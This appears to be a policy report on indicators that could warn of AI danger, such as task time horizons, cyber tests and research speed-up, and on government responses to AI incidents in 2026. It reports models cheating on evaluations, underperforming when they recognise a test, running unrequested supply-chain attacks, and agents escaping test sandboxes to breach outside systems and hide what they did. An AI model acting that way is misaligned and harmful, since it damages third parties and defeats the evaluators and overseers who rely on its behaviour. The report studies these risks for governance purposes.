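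### Designing an alarm

Graded levels let officials respond to weak evidence without taking the most expensive step. Suppose an alarm has four conditions, and each one holds in 80 per cent of real emergencies and 20 per cent of harmless events, independently of the others. If all four must hold, the alarm will detect 41 per cent of real emergencies and go off in 0.2 per cent of harmless events. If any two are enough, it will detect 97 per cent of emergencies but also go off in 18 per cent of harmless events. Real conditions tend to occur together, which makes the difference between the two rules smaller.

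WHO uses the looser kind of rule to decide when a country must notify it, which makes sense because a notification is a small burden. For AI, a government might have to share information with others when two of four warning signs appear, while inspectors might get new powers only when all four do. A rule as strict as the one for the pandemic bonds would be a poor way to decide when to start an investigation.

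Whoever declares an emergency also needs to be able to disappoint powerful member states. WHO's Director-General depends on member states for election and money. Still, in July 2022 Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared mpox an emergency, although nine members of his advisory committee opposed it and six supported it. He had just won his second and, under WHO rules, last term, which may have made the decision easier. An AI body could give this power to one official with a single fixed term and publish the advice that official receives. The UN's AI panel would be a poor choice for this role, since it reports only findings that already have broad scientific support.

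Each alarm level should release money or start a duty immediately. WHO's declaration mainly produces advice, and in 2026 the money depended on donors who paid late. The bonds had money ready but used the wrong trigger. A better system would combine the two approaches by putting money in a fund beforehand and letting an official release part of it on a declaration. But duties have to suit what the level measures, or governments will repeat the vaccine purchases of 2009. A low level for AI might require a company to preserve its records of an incident, which would cost little and help investigators even if the danger turned out to be small.

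An alarm will also fail if people who report trouble suffer for it. In November 2021, South African scientists reported the Omicron variant of the Covid-19 virus, and within days dozens of countries had restricted travel from southern Africa. After the 2026 declaration, WHO advised every country to keep its borders open, but within days the United States barred travellers from Congo, Uganda and South Sudan, and Canada suspended immigration documents for residents of the same countries. Völkerrechtsblog argues that such measures discourage governments from reporting future outbreaks. The regulations require states that go beyond WHO's advice to justify their measures, but give WHO no way to stop them.

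AI companies would face a similar problem if disclosing an incident lost them customers while their competitors stayed silent. One remedy is to keep early reports confidential, as WHO normally does until it declares an emergency or confirms international spread. Another is to make hiding an incident worse for a company than reporting it. Employees who raise concerns need protection too. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about the new virus.

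Finally, somebody has to be able to turn the alarm off. WHO's recommendations expire after three months, but the emergency lasts until the Director-General ends it. WHO's polio emergency, declared in May 2014, was still in force more than ten years later. Bank capital rules are easier to relax. The Bank of England cut its extra capital requirement to zero on 11 March 2020 so that banks could keep lending during the pandemic. An AI alarm could end automatically after six months unless the official who declared it published reasons for renewing it. New inspection powers could lapse at the same time, while the inspectorate kept its staff and records for the next alarm.

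## AI indicators: what they measure and how much warning they give

Researchers, companies and one government institute already publish several indicators that an AI alarm could use, but none has an internationally agreed level at which governments should act.

### Task time horizons

The most closely watched series comes from METR, a nonprofit of about 30 people in Berkeley, California. It pays skilled programmers and other specialists to do computer tasks and records how long they take, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. AI agents then attempt each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

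probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon, and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the agent succeeds half the time.

The horizon is much shorter when a higher success rate is required. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent success but only 27 minutes at 80 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. A curve through both points would still give the model about a 30 per cent chance of completing a 20-hour task.

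*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. METR's fits, which Poleg reproduces with data to April 2026, give 188 days for the whole series and 129 days since 2023. *METR Time Horizons* gives about 3.5 months for models released since 2024. The horizon would grow about threefold in a year at the slowest of these rates and tenfold at the fastest.

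The time-horizon scale may explain some of the variation. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Difficulty rises more regularly on longer tasks, including those of 2.5 and 15 hours.

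Those were the two trigger levels, for doubling times of four and seven months, in the earlier example of an institution that takes two years to build. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, initially scored 2 hours 17 minutes, just short of the lower level. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed that level in November with 2 hours 53 minutes, according to Transformer's *The unseen acceleration*. In January 2026 METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 (METR, 2026). GPT-5 now scores about three hours, according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). Measured on the larger set of tasks, AI had already passed the lower level in August 2025, but nobody could have known that at the time.

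On 8 May 2026, METR published a score of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Naam writes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the same model scored about four hours at 80 per cent success.

| Version of the measure | Passed 2.5 hours | Passed 15 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent success, original tasks | November 2025 | – |
| 50 per cent success, enlarged set | August 2025 | May 2026 |
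| 80 per cent success | By May 2026 | Only by extrapolation |

The time horizon would take 18 months to grow from 2.5 hours to 15 if it doubled every seven months, and ten months if it doubled every four. It actually took six to nine months, depending on the start date used, though the error in the scores makes this a rough comparison.

### Where the time horizon stops working

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it used for these scores. Measuring a model's horizon requires tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it completes, but only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more. Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 12 hours in February 2026, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 5 to 66 hours. If horizons double every four months, that interval covers more than a year of progress. Lee reports that David Rein of METR has insisted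 that the estimates are very noisy.

The error METR corrected in March 2026 was small by comparison. It lowered recent scores by up to 20 per cent (METR, 2026), or little more than a month of progress at the same rate.

Cheating causes a much larger problem. In June 2026 METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted the runs in which the model cheated. The first figure is below the 15-hour trigger and the other two are far above it. METR did not regard any of them as robust. An agreement that used this measure would have to settle beforehand how to count runs with cheating, and the cheating may itself be a warning sign.

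Companies can also influence the score. OpenAI and Anthropic have competed for the longest horizon, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, so they have a reason to train on tasks like METR's. *How to game the METR plot* adds that, given the shape of METR's curve, a new model that solves just one more task is almost certain to continue the trend. If a high score brought inspectors, companies would instead have a reason to score low, and might keep their best models away from testers. METR gets most of its money from philanthropies, but it accepts free computing credits from the companies and needs their cooperation to test unreleased models.

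The tasks are mostly self-contained software problems that a computer can score. METR (2026) found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks where an AI must use a computer by looking at the screen. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the data on how long people take to complete the tasks come from a small, biased sample. METR says its tasks are more like the work of a new contractor than that of an employee who knows the project.

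*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest update, came out on 20 November and added longer and more open-ended tasks. AI continued to improve exponentially on some work but was weaker on tasks that required judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR also asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful.

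This weakness may make the time horizon misleading for some dangers but not others. An AI would need judgement to run a research programme alone, so a trigger based on easily marked tasks might fire too early. Breaking into computers would take much less judgement, because it is easy to tell whether a break-in has worked.

### Cyber capability

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, measures how well models attack computer systems. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), it estimated that the length of cyber task a model could complete unaided was doubling roughly every eight months. By May 2026, when it published *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, new models were ahead of that trend.

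In September 2026 the Institute reported on its tests of an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the cyber safeguards switched off. Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other systems rely on, in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3 per cent of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). Nobody had asked for the attacks, and the targets were outside the assignment, so the results measure what a model tends to do as well as what it can do.

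These tests can give governments a warning before a model's public release, which makes them more useful than most of METR's public scores. But the Institute relies on companies for early access, and a company could submit a weaker version. A model that can distinguish tests from ordinary use might also score below its ability. Even an accurate score does not predict how much damage will follow, because defenders can use the same skills to find and fix weaknesses before attackers exploit them.

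### Automation of AI research

If AI speeds up AI research, every other indicator may rise faster. Measuring that speedup requires data that only the developers have. Anthropic let four METR researchers examine its internal records and interview staff between August and October 2026.

Anthropic's models improved 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before on the company's own index of test scores, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR allowed for other sources of error and put the speed-up at roughly two times, possibly anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the gain.

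METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, though with great uncertainty. It ruled out faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train a model, as an explanation. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Naam notes that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration.

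Outsiders cannot settle this disagreement, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that the removed evidence was commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

Anthropic's employees also estimated in informal polls that its latest model made them up to 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence. Even if the estimates were accurate, the company as a whole could be speeding up by much less. If AI did half of the work 12 times as fast and left the other half unchanged, the work overall would go only about 1.8 times as fast.

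AI progress looks less dramatic in real work than in test scores. Using data that OpenAI and Google published about their own research, Naam calculates that AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks that would take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's series give task lengths 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than those estimates predict.

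Part of the gap comes from the units, since an employee may finish a familiar task up to ten times as fast as the people METR hires. Researchers may also give AI harder work as it improves, which would hide some of the progress. But METR also found limits in a separate experiment. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model and were cheaper than human researchers only up to budgets of between $0 and $3,300.

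If METR is right about Anthropic and the same speedup applied to time horizons, their doubling time would fall from four months to two. In the earlier example, the trigger for a two-year building project would fall from 2.5 hours to about two minutes, a level AI passed years ago.

### Training compute and perplexity

A company knows how much computing power it will need before it trains a model, so training compute gives the earliest warning. Jaime Sevilla and Edu Roldán of the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute used in the largest training runs was growing four to five times a year, or doubling every five to six months. The EU's AI Act already presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

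*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett 2025) asked experts about 98 statements and found broad support for using several types of threshold, but disagreement over the role of training compute. Training compute doesn't directly measure danger, and better methods let developers achieve the same result with less compute. A trigger based on how fast training compute was growing would have missed the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic. Companies could also stay under a limit by dividing their training into stages, unless the rules counted the stages together.

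In November 2026 OpenAI published a different series and proposed it as a way to pace development, as the blogger Zvi, in *AI #196*, reports. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(average of −log p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. A perplexity of 10 means the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely options, so lower is better.

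Developers can measure perplexity during training, and it would reflect improvements from better methods as well as from more computing power. To compare companies, an outside body would need to test every model on the same secret text and adjust for differences in how models divide text into pieces. Nobody knows what level of perplexity would correspond to a dangerous ability, and the measure leaves out later training, when much of a model's skill at long tasks develops.

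### Serious incidents

An incident is hard to dismiss, but it usually gives little or no warning of the harm it causes. It may also take time to understand. OpenAI needed about a week to discover that its own agents had probably carried out the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

The number of reported incidents also depends on how widely people use AI and how willing they are to report trouble. If use grew tenfold and incidents fivefold, AI would cause half as much harm per use but five times as much in total. A company that searched its records carefully would look worse than one that did not, so companies need the same duty to report for comparisons between them to be fair.

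Near misses can give earlier warning. Aviation authorities collect them for this reason, as The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* points out. Tests can also provoke them. Anthropic's Siren, for example, places AI agents in 26 restricted environments and tempts them to escape, according to Zvi. Researchers can run such a test before release and repeat it on the next model, although a model may behave differently outside the test.

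### Companies' declared thresholds

Nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which they promise extra precautions. The companies share no benchmark, and each decides for itself when a model has reached its threshold, according to The Korea Times.

In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model at the "High" level for cyber. On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model at the "Critical" level. The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework reserved this level for models that could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected customers on 3 September, with the model's most advanced cyber abilities restricted.

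The Critical designation gave other governments almost no time to prepare. The High designation gave them seven months, which would have been enough time to use an existing inspectorate but not to build one. Governments could learn little about competitors' models from either designation, because other companies use different definitions.

Anthropic's threshold for research is two years of progress in one. In August, it said it did not believe it had reached this point. According to Zvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the METR researcher Ajeya Cotra has since read her colleagues' findings as showing that it had. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 spans the threshold. Judged by the best estimate, the threshold is about as likely to have been met as not. It would clearly have been met if only the top of the range had to exceed two, and clearly not if the bottom had to. An international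 trigger would therefore need a rule for handling uncertainty as well as a number.

Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, self-improvement reached the Critical threshold if an AI could do research better than top human scientists, or if progress ran at five times the 2024 pace for several months. A company could confirm the second condition only after several months of very rapid development. *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations* argues that the threshold is too permissive, that its indicators can't be measured, and that an outside body should decide when it has been reached. This would remove the company's conflict of interest, but the outside body would still need the company's data.

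### Indicators of opportunity

Governments that want to share AI's benefits need to know who is missing out. One indicator is the concentration of computing power. The EU holds about 5 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, according to The Korea Times. Squaring and adding the shares of the United States (75 per cent), China (15 per cent) and the EU gives 0.59, on a scale where 1 means that a single owner has everything. Governments could track this number each year. But a state can also rent computing power abroad, so a measure of ownership understates what it can use and overstates what it can count on in a crisis.

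Adoption rates measure use more directly. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimated that 24.7 per cent of working-age people in richer countries used generative AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 14.1 per cent in poorer ones. The estimate relies on data from Microsoft's own products and counts someone who tried a chatbot the same as a clinic that uses one every day. A fund for AI would also need figures on results, such as whether patients got better treatment.

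Access to evaluation receives less attention. The network of AI safety institutes includes Britain, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and Singapore, according to The Korea Times. Kenya is the only African country on this list. Most governments cannot test for themselves whether a model is safe in their languages or suitable for their hospitals. Useful indicators would include how many countries can run such tests and how long each waits for access to a new model.

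A false alarm costs less here. If governments overestimated the gap and trained too many evaluators, those people could still do useful work.

### Expert forecasts

Forecasts can give more warning than any measurement because they concern systems that do not exist yet, but they vary widely. In November 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the *AI 2027* scenario, wrote that an "intelligence explosion" now seemed likely in 2027. Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, saw a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or a government would be overthrown. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes both but reports that most people even in the AI safety community expect such extreme risks in a few years rather than a few months.

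Other experts expect artificial general intelligence to take decades. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median date of 2050 among experts who assume it will arrive this century. Its definition is demanding, since the AI must outperform nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Forecasts therefore differ partly because they use different definitions.

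Forecasts are easier to check when they give a number on a known scale. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the longest AI time horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th-to-80th percentile range of 15 to 40 hours. By March she thought this was much too conservative (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). In May Mythos Preview passed the bottom of her range, but METR's tasks measure reliably only up to 16 hours, so METR could not show whether the true figure was 20, 40 or 80 hours.

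Another forecast failed more clearly. Some researchers measure how long a task AI can complete without first writing out its reasoning, which matters because people can check written reasoning for signs of trouble. One team used data up to April 2026 to produce a median forecast that this horizon could exceed seven minutes by 2028. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that Astra, released in September 2026, has a horizon of probably 15 to 40 minutes.

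Forecasters have also overestimated progress. In 2025, Greenblatt had seen fairly strong arguments that the main time horizon could reach eight hours by August, but GPT-5 scored between two and three hours that month. But for 2026 he expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3, according to Zvi, whereas METR's estimate for Anthropic was about two. A few chosen examples cannot establish that forecasters are biased towards caution, but they do show that respected forecasters can be wrong by years.

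This disagreement is a good reason to prefer conditions to calendar deadlines. Suppose one government expects dangerous systems in 2028 and another expects them in 2045. If a treaty started inspections in 2030, the first would think that was too late and the second would think it was 15 years early. Both might accept inspections that begin when AI passes an agreed test, because the first would expect protection in time and the second would expect little burden for years.

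That works only if both trust the test and expect it to remain usable. METR published its first set of tasks in March 2025, and 14 months later it warned that even an enlarged set could not reliably measure the best model. Fixed dates are still useful for reviewing the measure, but once a year may not be often enough.

### The evidence dilemma

The International AI Safety Report of January 2025 describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early on limited evidence may adopt measures that prove useless or unnecessary, while those that wait for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared for a sudden jump in capability. Collingridge saw a similar conflict between knowing a technology's effects and being able to control it. But AI companies already hold some of the missing evidence, so governments could get it without waiting for the technology to spread.

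In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argue that policy should both use evidence and help produce it. They want companies to disclose more about how they manage risks, governments to monitor harm after release, and the law to protect outside researchers who test models in good faith. Many of the same researchers had earlier proposed working out in advance which policies should follow from which findings. This could keep governments from setting up an inspectorate to address the wrong danger.

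Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell warn in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that setting too high a standard of proof means neglecting real risks. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies delayed regulation for years by calling for more research. Researchers also study harms that are easy to measure more than harms that are diffuse or have not happened yet, and AI companies influence much of the research. Casper and colleagues therefore think the first aim of regulation should be to make evidence available, through measures such as registering models, giving outsiders access and protecting whistleblowers.

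The two groups agree on much of this but differ in emphasis on how cautious to be while evidence is missing. Casper and colleagues have the stronger case when a company controls the evidence. If nobody has studied a risk, ignorance is a fair reason for a small, reversible step. Anthropic, however, has figures it will not publish. Its reasons may be good, but a rule that required public proof would reward every company that withheld its figures.

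Giving inspectors confidential access would deal with part of the problem. In a 2025 submission to the US government, METR recommended measuring how far leading developers had automated their research. Anthropic has since promised six METR staff "employee-like" access. Mother Jones notes that the company still decides whether to allow such access, and that the arrangement falls far short of the independence expected of bank examiners. Governments could give companies a reason to allow independent checks by assuming the worrying end of an estimate until one had been done.

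### Which indicators lead

How much warning an indicator gives depends on when someone can take the reading.

| Earliest reading | Indicator | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Before or during training | Training compute, perplexity | The link to danger is weak |
| Before release | Time horizons, cyber tests and escape tests on internal models | The model may cheat, hold back or escape testing |
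| While developers use their models | Speed of AI research | The company controls the evidence |
| After a company's own assessment | Declared thresholds | The company may be late or change the definition |
| After release | Adoption, scores of public models | Better models may already exist inside companies |
| After something has gone wrong | Incidents | The harm may already be done |

Training compute and perplexity give the earliest warning but are the least specific, so they are better for deciding which models to examine than for deciding whether to build an institution. Tests on unreleased models are more specific and still leave some time to act. The speed of research indicates how quickly the other warnings will go out of date, though it does not measure a danger directly.

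Serious incidents mostly confirm that a danger exists, although a minor incident can warn of a worse one. When a model reaches a company's capability threshold, it confirms what the developer already believes, unless the threshold is a lower level, such as OpenAI's High, that gives warning of a higher one. Adoption shows how many people AI could help or harm, but it lags behind capability.

The same test can be a leading or a lagging indicator, depending on who sees the result. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, but the public did not learn until 5 November how much they had changed the trend. An international body with access to the models' scores could have had up to four months' more warning without a new measure.

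## How governments responded to the AI incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. On 30 July, Anthropic said that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency. The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reports that the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said in September that an OpenAI agent had got into a government website in June and read non-public files. OpenAI's agents also targeted several American government sites, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*.

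None of these incidents caused mass harm, but they happened outside the laboratory and affected governments as well as companies. They are therefore a recent test of whether warnings alone can get states to build institutions.

### Ten weeks to a cluster of responses

| Date (2026) | Days after 16 July | Actor | Step | Function | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 September | 67 | UN Scientific Panel | Brief on the Hugging Face breach | Assessment | No |
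| 23 September | 69 | UN Security Council | Briefing by scientists and company heads | Convening | No |
| 25 September | 71 | United States and China | AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents | Convening, sharing warnings | Political promise |
| 29 September | 75 | White House and six companies | Accord on internal controls and outside audits | National self-regulation | No, voluntary |
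| 19 November | 126 | United States and China | Human involvement in military decisions that use AI | A shared principle | Political promise |
| 24 November | 131 | A UN General Assembly committee | Draft resolution supporting the Panel and the Global Dialogue | Assessment, convening | No |

Four of the six steps came within nine days of each other, but this does not show that governments needed ten weeks to react. World leaders gather in New York every September, and China's president, Xi Jinping, visited Washington in the same week. The Security Council had also met on AI in 2023 and 2024, according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. Most of the 2026 meetings would probably have taken place without the incidents, which had more influence on what people discussed there.

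### The Panel's brief

The brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is the response most clearly prompted by the breach. The Panel found that three conditions for losing control of an AI system had occurred together outside a laboratory: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. The Panel defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system.

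The immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. The Panel was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. It warned against treating uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable, though it did not predict a severe loss of control. It also suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, because a failure in one company could spread across borders.

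The Panel's members assessed the breach in less than half the time their preliminary report had taken, and released an unedited version of the brief so it would be ready for the leaders in New York. A light institution can evidently move fast when it already has members and a secretariat, although here the Panel was explaining something that had already happened.

### What the Security Council heard

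France convened the meeting of 23 September. Bengio, the Panel's co-chair, asked governments to agree on how to define and report AI incidents. Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, wanted common standards for measuring what frontier systems can do, and secure channels for warning governments and the operators of critical infrastructure. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a narrow agreement against using AI to develop biological weapons, and systems that would let states verify what frontier models can do, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

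Two companies that a stronger international institution would regulate were asking for standards and some verification. Their support removes one obstacle, though companies risk little by endorsing rules they don't expect governments to adopt. The meeting was only a briefing. The UN Security Council can impose duties on every UN member, but the United States and China can each veto them.

Several governments wanted stronger international rules on AI. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said Britain would push for common global standards when it leads the G20 in 2027, according to Financial Express' *AI leaders warn UN over 'killer robots'*. The French foreign minister compared the moment to the early days of nuclear technology and called for international regulation.

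Hugging Face's co-founder, Clément Delangue, told the Council that his company had used a Chinese model to defend itself because comparable American tools had more restrictions. His account complicates the argument for restricting access to AI, because supporters of open models can cite the company's defence just as supporters of international controls can cite the attack.

Writing in IPS Journal, the former OECD chief of staff objects to the choice of the Security Council because its mandate is peace and security, so the meeting left out discrimination, effects on jobs, unequal access to computing power, and young people's mental health. Bengio was the only briefer from outside the industry. Apart from member states' representatives, none of the speakers were women or came from the Global South or civil society.

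These harms were omitted, and they are already affecting people. But the Council would be a poor place to deal with most of them, because five states hold vetoes and many members said it should not intrude on the work of other UN agencies. The greater risk is that security will take up the time leaders are willing to give to AI. None of the September steps in the table gave a poorer country computing power, training or money.

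### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

After Xi's visit, the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred name for AI, and China confirmed an "AI Dialogue" the next day. Both governments said they would exchange views on risks and benefits and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements. The United States promised the "next exchange" by November, which implies that officials had already been talking. The incidents may therefore have sped up existing talks.

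On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such exchanges would help prepare for common standards. But on 16 November, the US government tightened the rules on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries.

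Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days later. Bessent said they had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xi said more generally that the two countries should guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

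The principle extends a 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. It also covers a subject that the UN's Panel is not allowed to address. But neither side has described a way to check compliance, and "involved" could mean anything from planning an attack to pressing a button.

China promised more cooperation on AI in its account of the summit, but neither government announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. It is unclear whether the presidents' meeting counted as the exchange due in November. Veja reported on the day of the summit that officials still had to settle the details of the incident channel.

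Those details will largely determine whether the channel is useful. A government can pass on only what it knows, and even OpenAI took about a week to link its own agents to the July attack. If companies have no duty to tell their governments quickly, warnings sent through the channel will come late. The channel also has only two members, so Australia, where an American company's agent entered a government website, would learn nothing from it unless the United States or China chose to share the warning.

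### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord that no court can enforce. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. In *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the Associated Press described the accord as an agreement to "self-police".

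The accord is a national measure and gives other states no right to see an auditor's findings. It fits Leicht's argument that the United States has little need for a treaty to deal with its own companies. If the audits go ahead, they could also produce methods and trained people that an international body might later use. For now, a foreign government worried about an American model would have to trust the company, its auditor and the White House.

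### Why Washington refuses global rules

The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that "you cannot govern technology you do not understand". He wanted international bodies to share best practices that help each country build its own expertise. dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* reports that he also said the American government's main responsibility was to make advances in AI benefit its citizens and protect their liberty, and that rapid progress was no reason to constrain the technology with new global structures.

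Trump's reasons were more about competition. Arab News reports that he told the General Assembly that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot" and that he would not stifle something bigger than the Industrial Revolution. In Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", as quoted in The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

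Kratsios's point about understanding is a good objection to detailed worldwide rules, which could easily cover the wrong thing, but a weak one to an institution that gathers evidence. Yet the United States voted against appointing the experts the UN had chosen to do that. The IPS Journal article's answer to Kratsios would be to decide what an international body needs to do and then give it the expertise and money to do it.

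Trump's argument is harder to rebut by producing better evidence of danger. The theory of the veil of uncertainty predicts that a government confident of winning will argue this way. Bessent even presents the US lead as a safety measure, calling it the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

The United States does not object to every agreement, however. On 20 November Trump said the United States and China could work together on safeguards, and in the same remarks said "whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). He seems willing to make promises to China, the one rival he takes seriously, while refusing to give a worldwide body a say.

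### What Beijing wants

China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, asked the Security Council for better regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation, according to *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026). Much of his speech was about access. He accused "certain major Powers" of using monopoly to keep their technological edge, said that AI should not become a game for the rich, and called for open-source development. He also said that large technology companies should submit to the law and public oversight.

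In October China published a "Xiong'an Vision" that favours UN-centred rules and more open-source help for developing countries (Mills 2026, *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules*). Mills also cites a count by the UN's advisory body showing that 118 of the 193 member states had no part in seven major AI governance initiatives, and China has a receptive audience among those states.

China would also benefit from the openness it proposes, because its companies have won users around the world with cheaper models and American export controls limit the chips they can buy. Its concern for poorer countries may still be sincere. But its support for the UN is not an offer to let foreign inspectors into Chinese laboratories, and Chinese law alone could satisfy Fu's call for oversight.

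### A divided vote in November

On 24 November the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic matters, approved a Russian draft resolution supporting the UN's Panel and Dialogue. Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea co-sponsored it, according to the Russian news agency TASS. The draft affirms the UN's role in discussing non-military AI. According to *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, it also calls for wider access for developing countries and opposes a monopoly by a few states and companies.

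The vote was 79 to 57. Sputnik reports 42 abstentions, while EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) gives 47, the same figure it reports for a separate vote on trade.

Mills interprets the result as a deep split over who should make the rules for AI, but governments gave narrower reasons. The European Union said that the draft departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence another UN process before talks had begun. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. The United States said that the text favoured particular technologies.

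Norway also voted against the draft, although two months earlier its prime minister had launched a call for stronger control of frontier AI, which Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed (WAM, 2026). The 57 votes against therefore cannot all be read as opposition to a stronger institution, and the 79 in favour do not show support for inspections, which were not being voted on.

Still, shared alarm does not seem to have united governments. The Assembly had created the two bodies without a vote, and only two states had opposed the appointment of the Panel's members. After the incidents, the committee split over a text supporting the same bodies, perhaps partly because Russia had written it.

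Zambia abstained for a different reason, pointing out that nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to participate meaningfully in the second Global Dialogue. The full Assembly is due to vote on the draft in December, but even if it passes, it will not oblige any state to pay.

### Did the warnings work?

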